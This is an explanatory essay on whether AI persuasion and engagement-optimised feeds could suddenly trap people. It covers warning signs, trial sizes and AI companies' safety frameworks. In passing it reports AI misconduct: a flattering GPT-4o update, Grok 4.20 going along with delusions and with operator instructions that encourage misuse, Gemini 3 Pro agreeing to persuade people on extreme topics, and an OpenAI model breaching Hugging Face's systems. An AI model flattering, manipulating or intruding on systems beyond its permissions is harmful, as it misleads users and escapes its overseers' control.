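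The commenter also proposed a way to train a model to imitate people. Claude Opus 4.7 was known for identifying authors from their prose. A company could have a model write in someone's style and reward it when an identifier such as Opus names that person as the author. This would give writing something like the automatic test that programming already has. In a quick trial, however, the identifier usually attributed even clumsy imitations to the blogger, so a second system would have to check whether the text looked like a person's work.

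Others in the discussion doubted that companies could improve writing so easily. One thought AI creative writing had stagnated over the past year because a computer can't reliably check whether a story is good. This person gave a 94% chance that no novel written mostly by AI would top the New York Times bestseller list before 2030. Another expected that training AI to write for engagement would produce bait that convinced nobody. The proposed test also rewards resemblance, so a model could do well on it by imitating a dull writer.

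The strongest evidence that models have unused persuasive ability is a routine update to GPT-4o, which made it more persuasive by only 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. To make AI content suddenly hard to resist, a company would need to find far more unused ability than any published experiment has shown.

A software update can also spread very fast, because everyone who opens the app afterwards gets the new version without having to find it, buy it or learn how to use it. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users this way. Companies can reverse an update just as quickly if they notice the harm and want to.

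### Reasons to expect gradual change

New products usually spread more slowly than updates. Suppose a new app captures each susceptible person within a month of their first using it, but people start using it at an even rate over five years. The number of people captured would then rise steadily for five years, even though each person's life changed suddenly. Beth Barnes expected diffusion to take several years for similar reasons, and Daniel Kokotajlo also thought gradual change was more likely.

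Differences between people also make the change more gradual, as long as people aren't copying each other. If their limits vary twice as much, the pull has to rise twice as far to take the captured share from 2% to 50%. People also use different products, and a feed that holds a teenager's attention may bore an older adult.

History gives some further reason to doubt sudden leaps. Grace was reporting on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running study of 38 technological trends, including building heights, explosive power and the speed of Atlantic crossings. The researchers looked for events that clearly broke with the earlier trend and achieved at once what would have taken more than a century at the previous rate.

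The researchers found ten such jumps. Nuclear weapons are the most striking, because conventional explosives had improved only about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were thousands of times as powerful for their weight. On average, a given trend had a jump like this about once in a thousand years. That rate probably overstates how common jumps are, since the researchers picked many of the trends because they seemed likely to contain one. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and in labelling images, had a substantial jump.

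The survey's findings on smaller changes are less reassuring. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed fairly sharply at some point, and jumps often coincided with these changes. Grace suggests a jump may therefore signal faster progress to come, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Faster progress alone might leave regulators unable to keep up.

More importantly, the survey mostly measured what technologies could do, rather than how many people would suddenly change their behaviour in response to a small improvement. Its average of one jump in a thousand years is therefore good evidence against an unexplained leap in capability, but much weaker evidence against a social cascade.

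#### Do AI models gain abilities suddenly?

Language models have sometimes seemed to acquire abilities without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such an ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If persuasion worked this way, the modest results of today's models would be little help in predicting how persuasive the next generation will be.

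Many of these jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) points out that a sum with a five-digit answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit, this rises to 17%, and at 90% it rises to 59%. Accuracy per digit increases by 20 points at each step, but the test score increases by about 14 points and then 42.

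GPT-3 models' sudden improvement became a smooth one when researchers counted how many digits the models got wrong instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong. A larger test showed that the small models did better than chance even on the stricter, all-or-nothing score. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump against a continuous score and looking for changes inside the model that precede the jump.

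But scoring doesn't seem to explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, argues that some tasks, including translation into phonetic symbols and one kind of arithmetic, still show jumps when scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that some abilities improved sharply, even on continuous scores, once the model became good enough at predicting text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

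None of this work tested persuasion. In persuasion trials, which mostly use a continuous 100-point scale, larger models have produced smooth and fairly small gains. A sudden leap in persuasiveness from size alone therefore looks unlikely, though a new training method could produce one.

Many outcomes in daily life, however, are all-or-nothing. A person deletes an app or keeps it, and votes for one candidate or another. Suppose a lonely user stops talking to an AI companion the first time it writes something that breaks the illusion of friendship. If each message has a 95% chance of being good enough, the companion gets through 50 messages only 8% of the time. That rises to 61% if each message has a 99% chance, and to 95% if each has a 99.9% chance. A researcher who graded single messages would see a slight improvement, while the company would go from losing most of its users to keeping most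 of them. Nobody seems to have checked whether people respond this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether human judgement has such sharp cut-offs.

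## What signs would show that the threshold was near or already crossed?

The clearest sign would be many people trying and failing to leave AI-driven services, even with help. Nobody seems to publish regular counts of such people. The signs researchers measure are well short of the threshold, but the measurements usually arrive months late, and the best estimate of how much people use social media against their wishes dates from 2020.

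If a large share of people means one adult in ten, each sign can have a rough alarm level:

| Sign | Latest value | Alarm level | Delay | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's persuasive lead over human experts, straight after a conversation | 4.6 points over champion debaters, 5.9 over canvassers | None on its own | Up to 8 months | Humans type slowly and make fewer claims |
| AI's effect on opinions months later | 1.9 points | About 30 points after six months | About a year | The people who answer a follow-up may be unusual |
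| Self-control gap | 31% of social media use (2020) | More than half of all use | No new estimate since 2020 | A change in how much people think they should use |
| Fall in use when people get time limits or payments | 16% with limits, 39% with payments (2020) | Close to zero for one adult in ten, though they want to cut down | No new estimate since 2020 | Limits that are easy to ignore, or payments that are too small |
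| Failed attempts to leave | No regular figure | One adult in ten unable to stay away for a month, even with help | About 3 months, if a pollster asked | Needing the service for work or friends |
| Time people spend on an AI-made clip compared with a human-made one | No public figure | Twice as long, with no decline after several months | Hours for the company, unknown for everyone else | Novelty, or better placement in the feed |
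| Hours among the heaviest tenth of users | No public series | Eight hours a day, mostly unwanted | Hours for the company, unknown for everyone else | Unemployment, illness, or an app left running |
| Donations and purchases | AI won 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than canvassers did | One adult in ten spending money they can't spare and regretting it | Hours for a seller, months for everyone else | A good cause, or better targeting |

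The alarm levels are judgements based on the definition of the threshold, and no writer has proposed them. As for the signs themselves, Beth Barnes proposed tests of persuasion, and economists developed the measures of unwanted use. The sign of rising screen time comes from the 2025 story, in which Miro notices his screen time reports creeping up. The comparison between AI-made and human-made clips, the hours of the heaviest users and the spending sign follow from the forecast, but nobody seems to track them as warnings.

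### Signs in what people believe

Outperforming human experts at persuasion is a poor sign that an AI is near or past the threshold. An AI could beat every debater in the world by five points, and almost everyone could still be able to disagree with it.

The effect that remains months later is more informative. In their follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had a remaining effect of 1.9 points, 1.5 points more than the human persuaders, whose remaining 0.4 points could be chance. The AI's remaining effect would have to grow about sixteenfold to reach 30 points, roughly one standard deviation on such a scale.

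Immediate results can look far more alarming. Among people who had opposed the position they were assigned to discuss, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But a move from 45 to 55 on the scale would be enough to count as a change from opposition to support.

Barnes's hardest test would be a better sign, because it measures whether people who know that an AI may be lying still come to trust it more than other sources. Nobody appears to have run it. She also suggested a sign that needs no experiment. If brief messages could reliably convert people, she reasoned, we would see more people change their minds after seeing a particular piece of media. About 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. A jump in party switching would be worth investigating, although an unpopular president or a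 recession could also cause one.

Donations are harder to fake than opinions. The revised version of the debater paper reports that the AI got people to donate 14.7 pence more of their £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did, up from 10.8 pence in the June version. But people might happily give away part of an unexpected pound again, so donations would be a sign of the threshold only if people missed the money.

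Advertisers could see such a change first, since they know what people buy after seeing each advertisement. No company appears to publish figures that separate the effect of more persuasive advertisements from the effect of better targeting.

### Signs in how people spend their time

Many people say they use their phones too much. Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson (2026), in *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*, report that 53% of American adults say this, as do 70% of those under 30. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom found that 67% of online adults sometimes spend too long on their devices and 40% do so most days, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026).

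These figures are already far above one in ten, so they can't serve as the warning sign. In *About Half of U.S. Smartphone Owners Say They Spend Too Much Time* (2026), Nick Heer suspects that people may complain about their phone use partly because society approves of the complaint, though he hears the same complaint from friends and family. Someone can also regret an hour of scrolling every evening and still be able to quit.

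The survey that accompanied the 2020 experiment on time limits had more precise questions. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. The survey also covered signs of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down, and 41% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one. Failing to cut down is milder than being unable to leave, but pollsters could easily ask about both every year.

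Average use can hide large increases among the people most affected. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Suppose that 2% of users went from four hours a day to eight and a half, as Miro does, while everyone else's use stayed the same. Average use would rise by only about five minutes a day, which a company could easily attribute to a new feature or bad weather. The change would be much easier to see if the company published the hours of its heaviest tenth of users.

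Watch time for AI-made videos needs similar care, because it depends on how many of them a platform shows as well as how compelling they are. Suppose AI-made videos accounted for 40% of viewing time. If they also made up 40% of the clips shown, people would be watching them for as long as human-made ones, on average. If they made up only 20% of the clips, each would be holding viewers for about 2.7 times as long as a human-made one. The second case would be a much stronger sign, provided the platform had chosen at random who saw which.

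Even then, people might be watching longer because the videos were good. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing features that make people want more time on an app in future from features that make them want to restrict it. A platform could apply this by asking users on Sunday whether they want AI-made clips in their feed for the coming week, then leaving the clips in for a random sample of those who say no. The clips would be hard to resist if that group watched them for hours, and only annoying if they scrolled past.

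### How many people a trial needs

Suppose an AI shifts opinions by 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% chance of a false positive if the AI has no effect, the formula behind the earlier 16*s*²/*d*² rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 2² ≈ 3,500

A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin, also in standard errors, that gives an 80% chance of a significant result. The trial therefore needs about 7,000 people in total, split equally between the treatment and control groups. With only 1,000 people in each group, it would miss the effect about two times in three.

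Researchers need fewer participants when they ask for people's opinions before the conversation as well as after. If the two answers would have a correlation of 0.8 without any persuasion, about 1,300 people per group are enough, because the first answers account for most of the variation in the second.

Finding out whether AI has become more persuasive is harder. Suppose this year's model is 2 points more persuasive than last year's, and separate trials compare each model with a control group. Without using participants' earlier opinions, researchers would need about 7,000 people in each of the four groups, or 28,000 in all, because chance affects all four averages. Testing the two models against each other in one trial would take only about 3,500 people per model. Companies often withdraw old models, so researchers would have to arrange access to them in advance.

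Watching many signs creates the opposite problem, which is false alarms. If each of the eight signs in the table had a 5% chance of giving a false alarm at each check, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%. Checking every quarter for a year would raise this to 81%. One alarming number is therefore a reason to measure again. Several signs changing in the same year would be stronger evidence, for example if the heaviest users' hours rose, more people tried and failed to leave, and time limits stopped working.

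### How old the numbers are

Suppose the number of people unable to leave a service doubled every four months. It would grow eightfold in a year, so a report using year-old data would show 1.25% of adults affected when the true share was already 10%, the level assumed for the threshold.

At that rate, shorter delays between collecting data and publishing it also matter. The Pew Research Center asked Americans about their phones in the last week of May 2026 and published the results on 1 September. The number of people affected would have grown by about 70% in those three months. The trial against champion debaters began in October 2025 and its results came out in June 2026. Over that period, the number would have quadrupled.

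Nothing suggests that the number of trapped people is doubling this fast. Some quantities couldn't keep doubling for long. For example, a 13-point persuasive effect would reach 104 points on a 100-point scale after three doublings. But the number of people using a product can grow that quickly, especially when the product reaches them through an update.

Companies see much of this information within hours. Allcott and colleagues want them to share data on user behaviour with independent researchers, under privacy protections. This would help researchers detect changes in engagement sooner, but would speed up the detection of persuasion less, because that would still require surveys.

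### Noticing it from the inside

Being persuaded of something false usually feels much the same as learning something true, so people can't tell from the feeling which has happened.

In the debater trial, participants rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which is close to zero. Inaccurate claims also did as much as accurate ones to make people feel they had learned a lot. These results are some evidence that a sense of being deceived gives people very little protection from AI persuasion.

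Lost time is easier to notice than a false belief, since people often know they would rather be doing something else. But this awareness is too common to be a warning sign by itself. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other important goals. People also misjudge their own habits. In their original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song concluded that participants, who consistently used their phones more than they had predicted, were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

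The LessWrong post warns that the thought "well, who can really tell anymore" may be a sign that people are tricking themselves into doing something they would prefer not to do. For example, someone who has decided to skip AI-made videos might notice that a clip is AI-made, but think this and keep watching.

It is a good example because Miro had just recognised the clip, and the thought let him break his own rule without admitting it. The same thought is often reasonable, since some AI-made videos are hard to recognise. It becomes suspicious when a person has set a rule and the thought always occurs to them in time to excuse breaking it. Someone who never set a rule has nothing to compare this thought with.

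### Outside checks

The easiest check takes about a minute: a person estimates how long they spent on an app this week, then compares the estimate with the phone's record. A growing gap between the two would be a useful personal sign. Participants in *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (2025) were often surprised by how high their screen time was, and those with less self-control tended to misjudge it more.

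People can test whether they can still follow a plan by setting a limit on an app in advance and counting how often they override it. The best time to choose the limit is when the app isn't tempting, such as on Sunday morning for the week ahead. The limit has to be strict enough to matter, but a person may abandon a tool that never makes exceptions. *SwitchTube* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that self-control tools generally work better when they are harder to get around, and notes that people can easily ignore the limits in Apple's Screen Time.

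A delay is a good compromise. Some participants in the 2020 experiment had to wait two, five or twenty minutes before they could extend a limit. If the wish to keep watching fades during the wait, it was probably temptation, but someone who still wants the app after twenty minutes may have a good reason, such as answering a friend's message.

Failing to set a screen-time limit isn't necessarily strong evidence of poor self-control. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) found that some platforms put detailed screen-time controls behind several menus, and that YouTube, Instagram and TikTok all use different names for them. Someone may give up because they are tired of looking for the controls.

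Other people can notice things a log doesn't record. Over a drink, Yindi sees Miro bounce his leg and check the time, which his screen time report wouldn't show. It would help to ask a friend now to say something if they see a change later, since unrequested criticism is easier to dismiss. Friends can be wrong too, particularly if they dislike phones or use the same feed for even longer.

Beliefs need different checks. Before asking an AI about an important decision, a person can write down their current view and what evidence would change it. Afterwards, they can show the AI's argument to someone who disagrees and didn't get their view from the same system. Waiting also helps when the decision allows it, because most of the measured effect of a single conversation fades. But waiting only works if the person stops discussing the subject with the AI in the meantime, and it may also weaken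 a correct view.

### Leaving before the signs arrive

The best argument for the LessWrong author's advice to leave the social internet now is that people who wait for proof might get it only after they have lost the ability to act on it. Leaving early may be safer because it is usually easy to return.

The argument depends on more than late signs. Let *C* be what a person gives up by leaving now instead of waiting, *L* the loss if they become trapped, *p* the chance that feeds eventually become strong enough to trap them, and *w* the chance that they would notice and get out in time. Leaving now is worthwhile if:

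*p* × (1 − *w*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose being trapped would be 20 times as bad as leaving early. If *p* is 10%, leaving early is worthwhile only if the person would otherwise have less than a 50% chance of getting out in time. If *p* is 4%, it isn't worthwhile even if no warning would ever come. Late signs strengthen the case for leaving early, but someone who thinks Miro's future is very unlikely can accept everything above about delays and still reasonably stay.

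At present, the average person would probably lose more by giving up social media completely than they would gain by avoiding unwanted use. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average social media user $4.62 every three weeks, or about $80 a year. They also cite estimates that individual platforms give Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, after subtracting any costs to users. Divided among the country's 254 million social media users, this is roughly $200 to $1,200 each.

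That comparison may exaggerate the benefits, since some people value a platform mainly because their friends are still on it. The average is also a poor guide for the 13% of participants with more than 100 unwanted minutes a day. Someone in that group might benefit from leaving even if feeds never improve again.

So far, people seem able to leave parts of the internet. *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community* (Gottfried, 2026) reports that people who left most often did so because they had lost interest, and that younger adults were more likely to leave. This is mildly reassuring, because people who get bored and leave aren't being held against their will. But it doesn't show that they could give up every feed, and some may have moved straight to another one. In Britain, the share of social media users who actively post, share or comment fell from 61% in 2024 to 49%, though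 people who post less may not be watching less. Some people also told Ofcom's researchers that they delete apps or leave their phones at home.

People who left the internet because of a false alarm might also lose touch with friends, miss job opportunities or give up a group for a rare illness, and they might not get all of that back by returning a few years later. If the most cautious people left first, those who stayed would have fewer friends to point out that something was wrong.

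Barnes raised a more serious worry about withdrawal, which is that people who fear manipulation may let themselves and their children see only material that fits their existing beliefs. Society could then split into isolated groups that can't cooperate or correct one another's mistakes. Leaving a video feed doesn't have to lead to this, since a person can still read newspapers and argue with neighbours. Leaving would also do little to protect them from a persuasive AI assistant at work.

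People may be able to get most of the benefit without leaving completely. Downloading YouTube channels, as the LessWrong author does, keeps the videos but removes the system that picks the next one. One reader, then in high school, made a rule to watch every YouTube Short through to the end at least once. About a year later, the reader stopped scrolling through them and now watches only one at a time. Others could keep messaging apps and delete the feeds, or use a blocker that a friend controls.

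A person could also take a month away from feeds once a year and note how hard it was. They would give up much less than by leaving for good. If the month was much harder than the previous year's, that would be a reason to stay away for longer. But anyone who seriously thinks feeds could become irresistible within a few months would need to test themselves more than once a year.

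## Who tests for dangerous persuasion, and what limits have they set?

AI companies do most of the testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute has run some of the largest trials on people. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all treat harmful manipulation as a risk, but none appears to have published a numerical limit on persuasion. Their rules mostly concern somebody misusing a single model, so they largely don't cover the prediction that there will be many products people can't stop using.

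The companies set out these rules in safety frameworks, documents that describe which dangerous abilities a developer looks for and what it will do if it finds one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added persuasion to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the current version (2026), a model reaches the "harmful manipulation" level if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that Google has identified. The change must also be likely to cause extra harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

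Google tests each new frontier model before its first public release. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to give warning before a model reaches the level. When a model passes the alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the level and plans a response. The response can be to move the alert threshold, if Google judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable.

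If a model does reach the level, Google can still release it. Google must first add safeguards, such as further training or account monitoring, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to release the model.

Google recommends only moderate security against theft for a model this manipulative, because it expects the harm to arrive relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This is nearly the opposite of the prediction that the change will come faster than anyone can respond. Most of the evidence on persuasion supports Google's view, since the effects of single conversations fade and new products usually take years to spread. But if the harm arrives quickly, Google's safeguards will be too weak.

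The rule for retesting has a similar weakness. When Google updates a model, it decides whether to repeat the full assessment based partly on the model's size and its scores on general tests. The routine update to GPT-4o that made it 3.5 points more persuasive probably didn't change its size. Google may run lighter versions of its manipulation tests on updates, but the framework doesn't require it to.

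### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had the most explicit limit. Its original framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyber-attacks, weapons and models acting on their own, and graded each risk from low to critical. Persuasion was critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is roughly the stronger sense of superpersuasion. OpenAI also committed not to release any model that still graded above medium after it added safeguards.

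OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the persuasion category. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and it decided persuasion did not qualify. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

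Persuasion seems to meet some of these criteria easily. Researchers have measured its effects on tens of thousands of people, which they have not done for several other AI risks. It fits the last criterion least well, because most of the measured effects wear off and a second conversation reversed the false beliefs in the conspiracy trial. Compulsive use would also fail that criterion, since people lose time to it gradually and can usually get some of that time back. A risk could therefore harm a very large number of people and still not qualify.

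Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, the group for risks that don't yet qualify for tracking. He had considered including persuasion one of the best parts of the original framework, partly because other companies' frameworks left it out.

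A year later, OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The document, written for regulators, explains how the company meets European and Californian rules. It names harmful manipulation as one of four serious risks. OpenAI sets three tiers of danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

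OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, since a laboratory trial can't show whether a propagandist will find an audience. But monitoring detects a problem only after people have been exposed to it, and OpenAI can monitor only its own services.

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another had approached a critical level of hacking ability. These events put pressure on OpenAI to deal with cyber-attacks but give it little reason to restore persuasion to the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes at length how the company keeps models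 off the internet during training and watches for misbehaviour.

### xAI, Anthropic and Meta

xAI, the company that makes Grok, groups manipulation with weapons and hacking as an ability that people could misuse. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it warns that models with superhuman powers of manipulation could be used for disinformation campaigns or damage society's ability to work out what is true. (A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model.) xAI has since issued a new framework, which took effect in June.

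Earlier versions of the framework from Anthropic, which makes Claude, mentioned highly persuasive models as a potential risk, but said the ability wasn't understood well enough for the company to make commitments about it. Its 2026 rewrite still centres on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated AI research. Meta has more data than almost anyone on what holds people's attention, but its 2025 framework dealt with cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and set no limit on persuasion.

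The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the companies in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits. According to the index, all five companies, including Meta, had published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear rule about who decides.

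### Two very different tests

xAI tested Grok 4.20's persuasiveness with a word game called MakeMeSay. Grok has up to 15 turns to get another AI model to say a secret codeword, and loses if the other model guesses the word or if Grok says it first. The other model was a version of Grok 3 Mini, a small xAI model. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion because it did so badly on such a simple test.

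That conclusion doesn't follow, because no person took part and xAI gives no human score for comparison, although it gives one for most of its biology tests. A model that is bad at sneaking a word into a conversation may also still be good at arguing about pensions. Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, yet versions of Grok were among the models in the trial that outperformed champion debaters. Outside evaluators tested an early version of Grok 4.20 for refusals and deceptive behaviour, but xAI mentions no outside check of the manipulation result.

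Other results in the same system card may be more relevant to the risk for ordinary users. In simulated conversations, Grok 4.20 went along with a user's delusions 2% of the time, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1. This matters for people like the woman who believed she was talking to her dead brother. Grok 4.20 was also better at following instructions from businesses that build products on it, but this made it cooperate more when those instructions encouraged misuse, as a company's instructions for a manipulative companion would. The violation rate in that test rose from 20% to 32%.

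Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 participants in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The rest read flashcards with common arguments about the same subject. Google then measured how much their opinions had changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

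On most measures, the chatbot influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but wasn't detectably better at changing minds. Google concluded that neither model came near the alert threshold, but didn't specify that threshold in its account of the trial.

The trial was also rather small for comparing two models, with only 421 people in the chatbot groups. Even with 421 people per model, it would probably have missed a difference of less than about six points on a 100-point scale with a spread of 30, or about three and a half points if Google made good use of people's earlier answers. The trial could therefore have missed an improvement as large as GPT-4o's, and it certainly could have missed several small ones in a row.

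Google DeepMind (2026) later described a better design with three groups. One group gets no AI help, another talks to a model told to persuade them, and the third talks to a model not explicitly told to do so. The third group is closest to ordinary use.

#### Outside checks

Google had outside testers send Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts, many about extremism and threats to democracy. They found that it rarely gave overtly harmful answers. They were testing what the model would write, so they didn't check Google's finding about how many people's minds it could change.

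Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) got a much more worrying result about willingness when they asked models to persuade people about subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, they report that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request without any trick to get round its safeguards. Both findings could be accurate, since a model may seldom volunteer something harmful and still produce it when asked directly. In the group's earlier tests, in August 2025, even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases, so the newer results also show that companies can reduce this quickly when they want to.

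Most testing still happens inside the companies, Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The article describes a new Anthropic paper arguing that single prompts and refusal rates can miss what a model does as a conversation develops. This is a serious problem for persuasion, because trust and attachment take time to form and even a trial like Google's lasts one conversation.

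### The UK AI Security Institute

Companies usually test their own models for dangerous persuasion, and the AI Security Institute is the main exception. Its researchers helped run the trial against champion debaters, the British study of 77,000 people that compared the effects of scale and post-training, and the four-week experiment with warm and cold companions. They published their methods and effect sizes, so others can challenge the results.

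But the institute can't set a limit, because it has no legal power to stop a release and companies give it early access to their models voluntarily. Its trials also take months to run and publish. It would be more useful as a warning system if it repeated one fixed trial on every major model, including after updates, and published each result within weeks.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour if it meets three conditions:

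- it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- it causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

The Act also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or poverty in a similar way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This ban comes closer to Miro's situation than any company's framework does. It covers harm that builds up over time, and a company can break it without intending harm. The European Commission's guidelines include the example of a game that uses AI to encourage compulsive play by giving each child unpredictable rewards. The ban would be harder to apply to an ordinary feed. A regulator would have to show that the feed's techniques were purposefully manipulative, when it may simply have kept whatever people watched longest,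 and that it caused significant harm to people who were also using four other apps. The Commission's case against TikTok relies on the Digital Services Act instead.

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The false accusation against the politician's advisor would fit this description well.

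The code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are legally binding, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the part on safety. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it meets the same duties. Under the code, signatories should also set measurable tiers for each of the four risks. OpenAI has not done this for manipulation, so its framework is an early test of how strictly the Commission will interpret the code.

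### What the limits leave out

The table compares these limits with three parts of the prediction:

| Limit | Compulsive use | Many products acting together | Content that other people make with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | Not named | No | Partly, because it covers misuse but only through interactions with the model |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Not named | No | Yes, where OpenAI can detect it on its own services |
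| AI Act ban | In serious cases, if the technique is manipulative | No, it judges each system separately | Yes, because it also binds whoever uses the system |
| EU code of practice | Not named | No, each developer assesses its own model | Partly, as something the model makes possible |

The frameworks leave out compulsive use mainly because they focus on severe harm. OpenAI's governance framework gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. If ten million people each lost two hours a day to videos they would rather not watch, there would be no single incident to investigate.

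The combined effect of many products is harder to see and may matter more. If six apps each add 15 unwanted minutes to someone's day, the person loses an hour and a half, but a company that tests only its own app will find no more than 15 minutes. Under its framework, Google may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. This is sensible for one release, because a determined propagandist would use another model. But if every company reasons this way, each release can look harmless while the combined effect keeps growing.

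Limits on persuasion can also miss content that people make with a model and post elsewhere. Someone can use a chatbot to write a hundred versions of a video script, film the best one and post it on TikTok. The people who watch it never interact with the model, so Google's definition doesn't obviously apply to them, and the AI company can't see whether they stopped scrolling. If the person used a free model on their own computer, the company that made it can't see the scripts either.

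### Who has the data

Different companies hold different parts of the evidence about these gaps. OpenAI can see how long people talk to ChatGPT and what they say. TikTok can see how long people watch each video, but often not whether an AI made it or which model was used. Three companies are better placed because they own both a major AI model and a major feed: Google has Gemini and YouTube, Meta has its AI app and Instagram, and xAI has Grok, which is built into the social network X. Each could check whether AI-made posts hold people's attention longer than ordinary ones, and whether people who talk to its chatbot more also find its feed harder to leave.

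If someone spends an hour each on YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT in one evening, each company has a record of only its own hour. The person's phone does record the total, so researchers could ask a large random sample of volunteers to share their screen-time reports every month and answer a few questions about how much of that time they wanted to spend. This would measure the combined effect directly, without needing any company's cooperation.

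Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. They could ask how many hours the heaviest users spend on a platform, or how long people watch clips labelled as AI-made. But the law was written for platforms and search engines, so it is much less useful for getting records from an AI companion.
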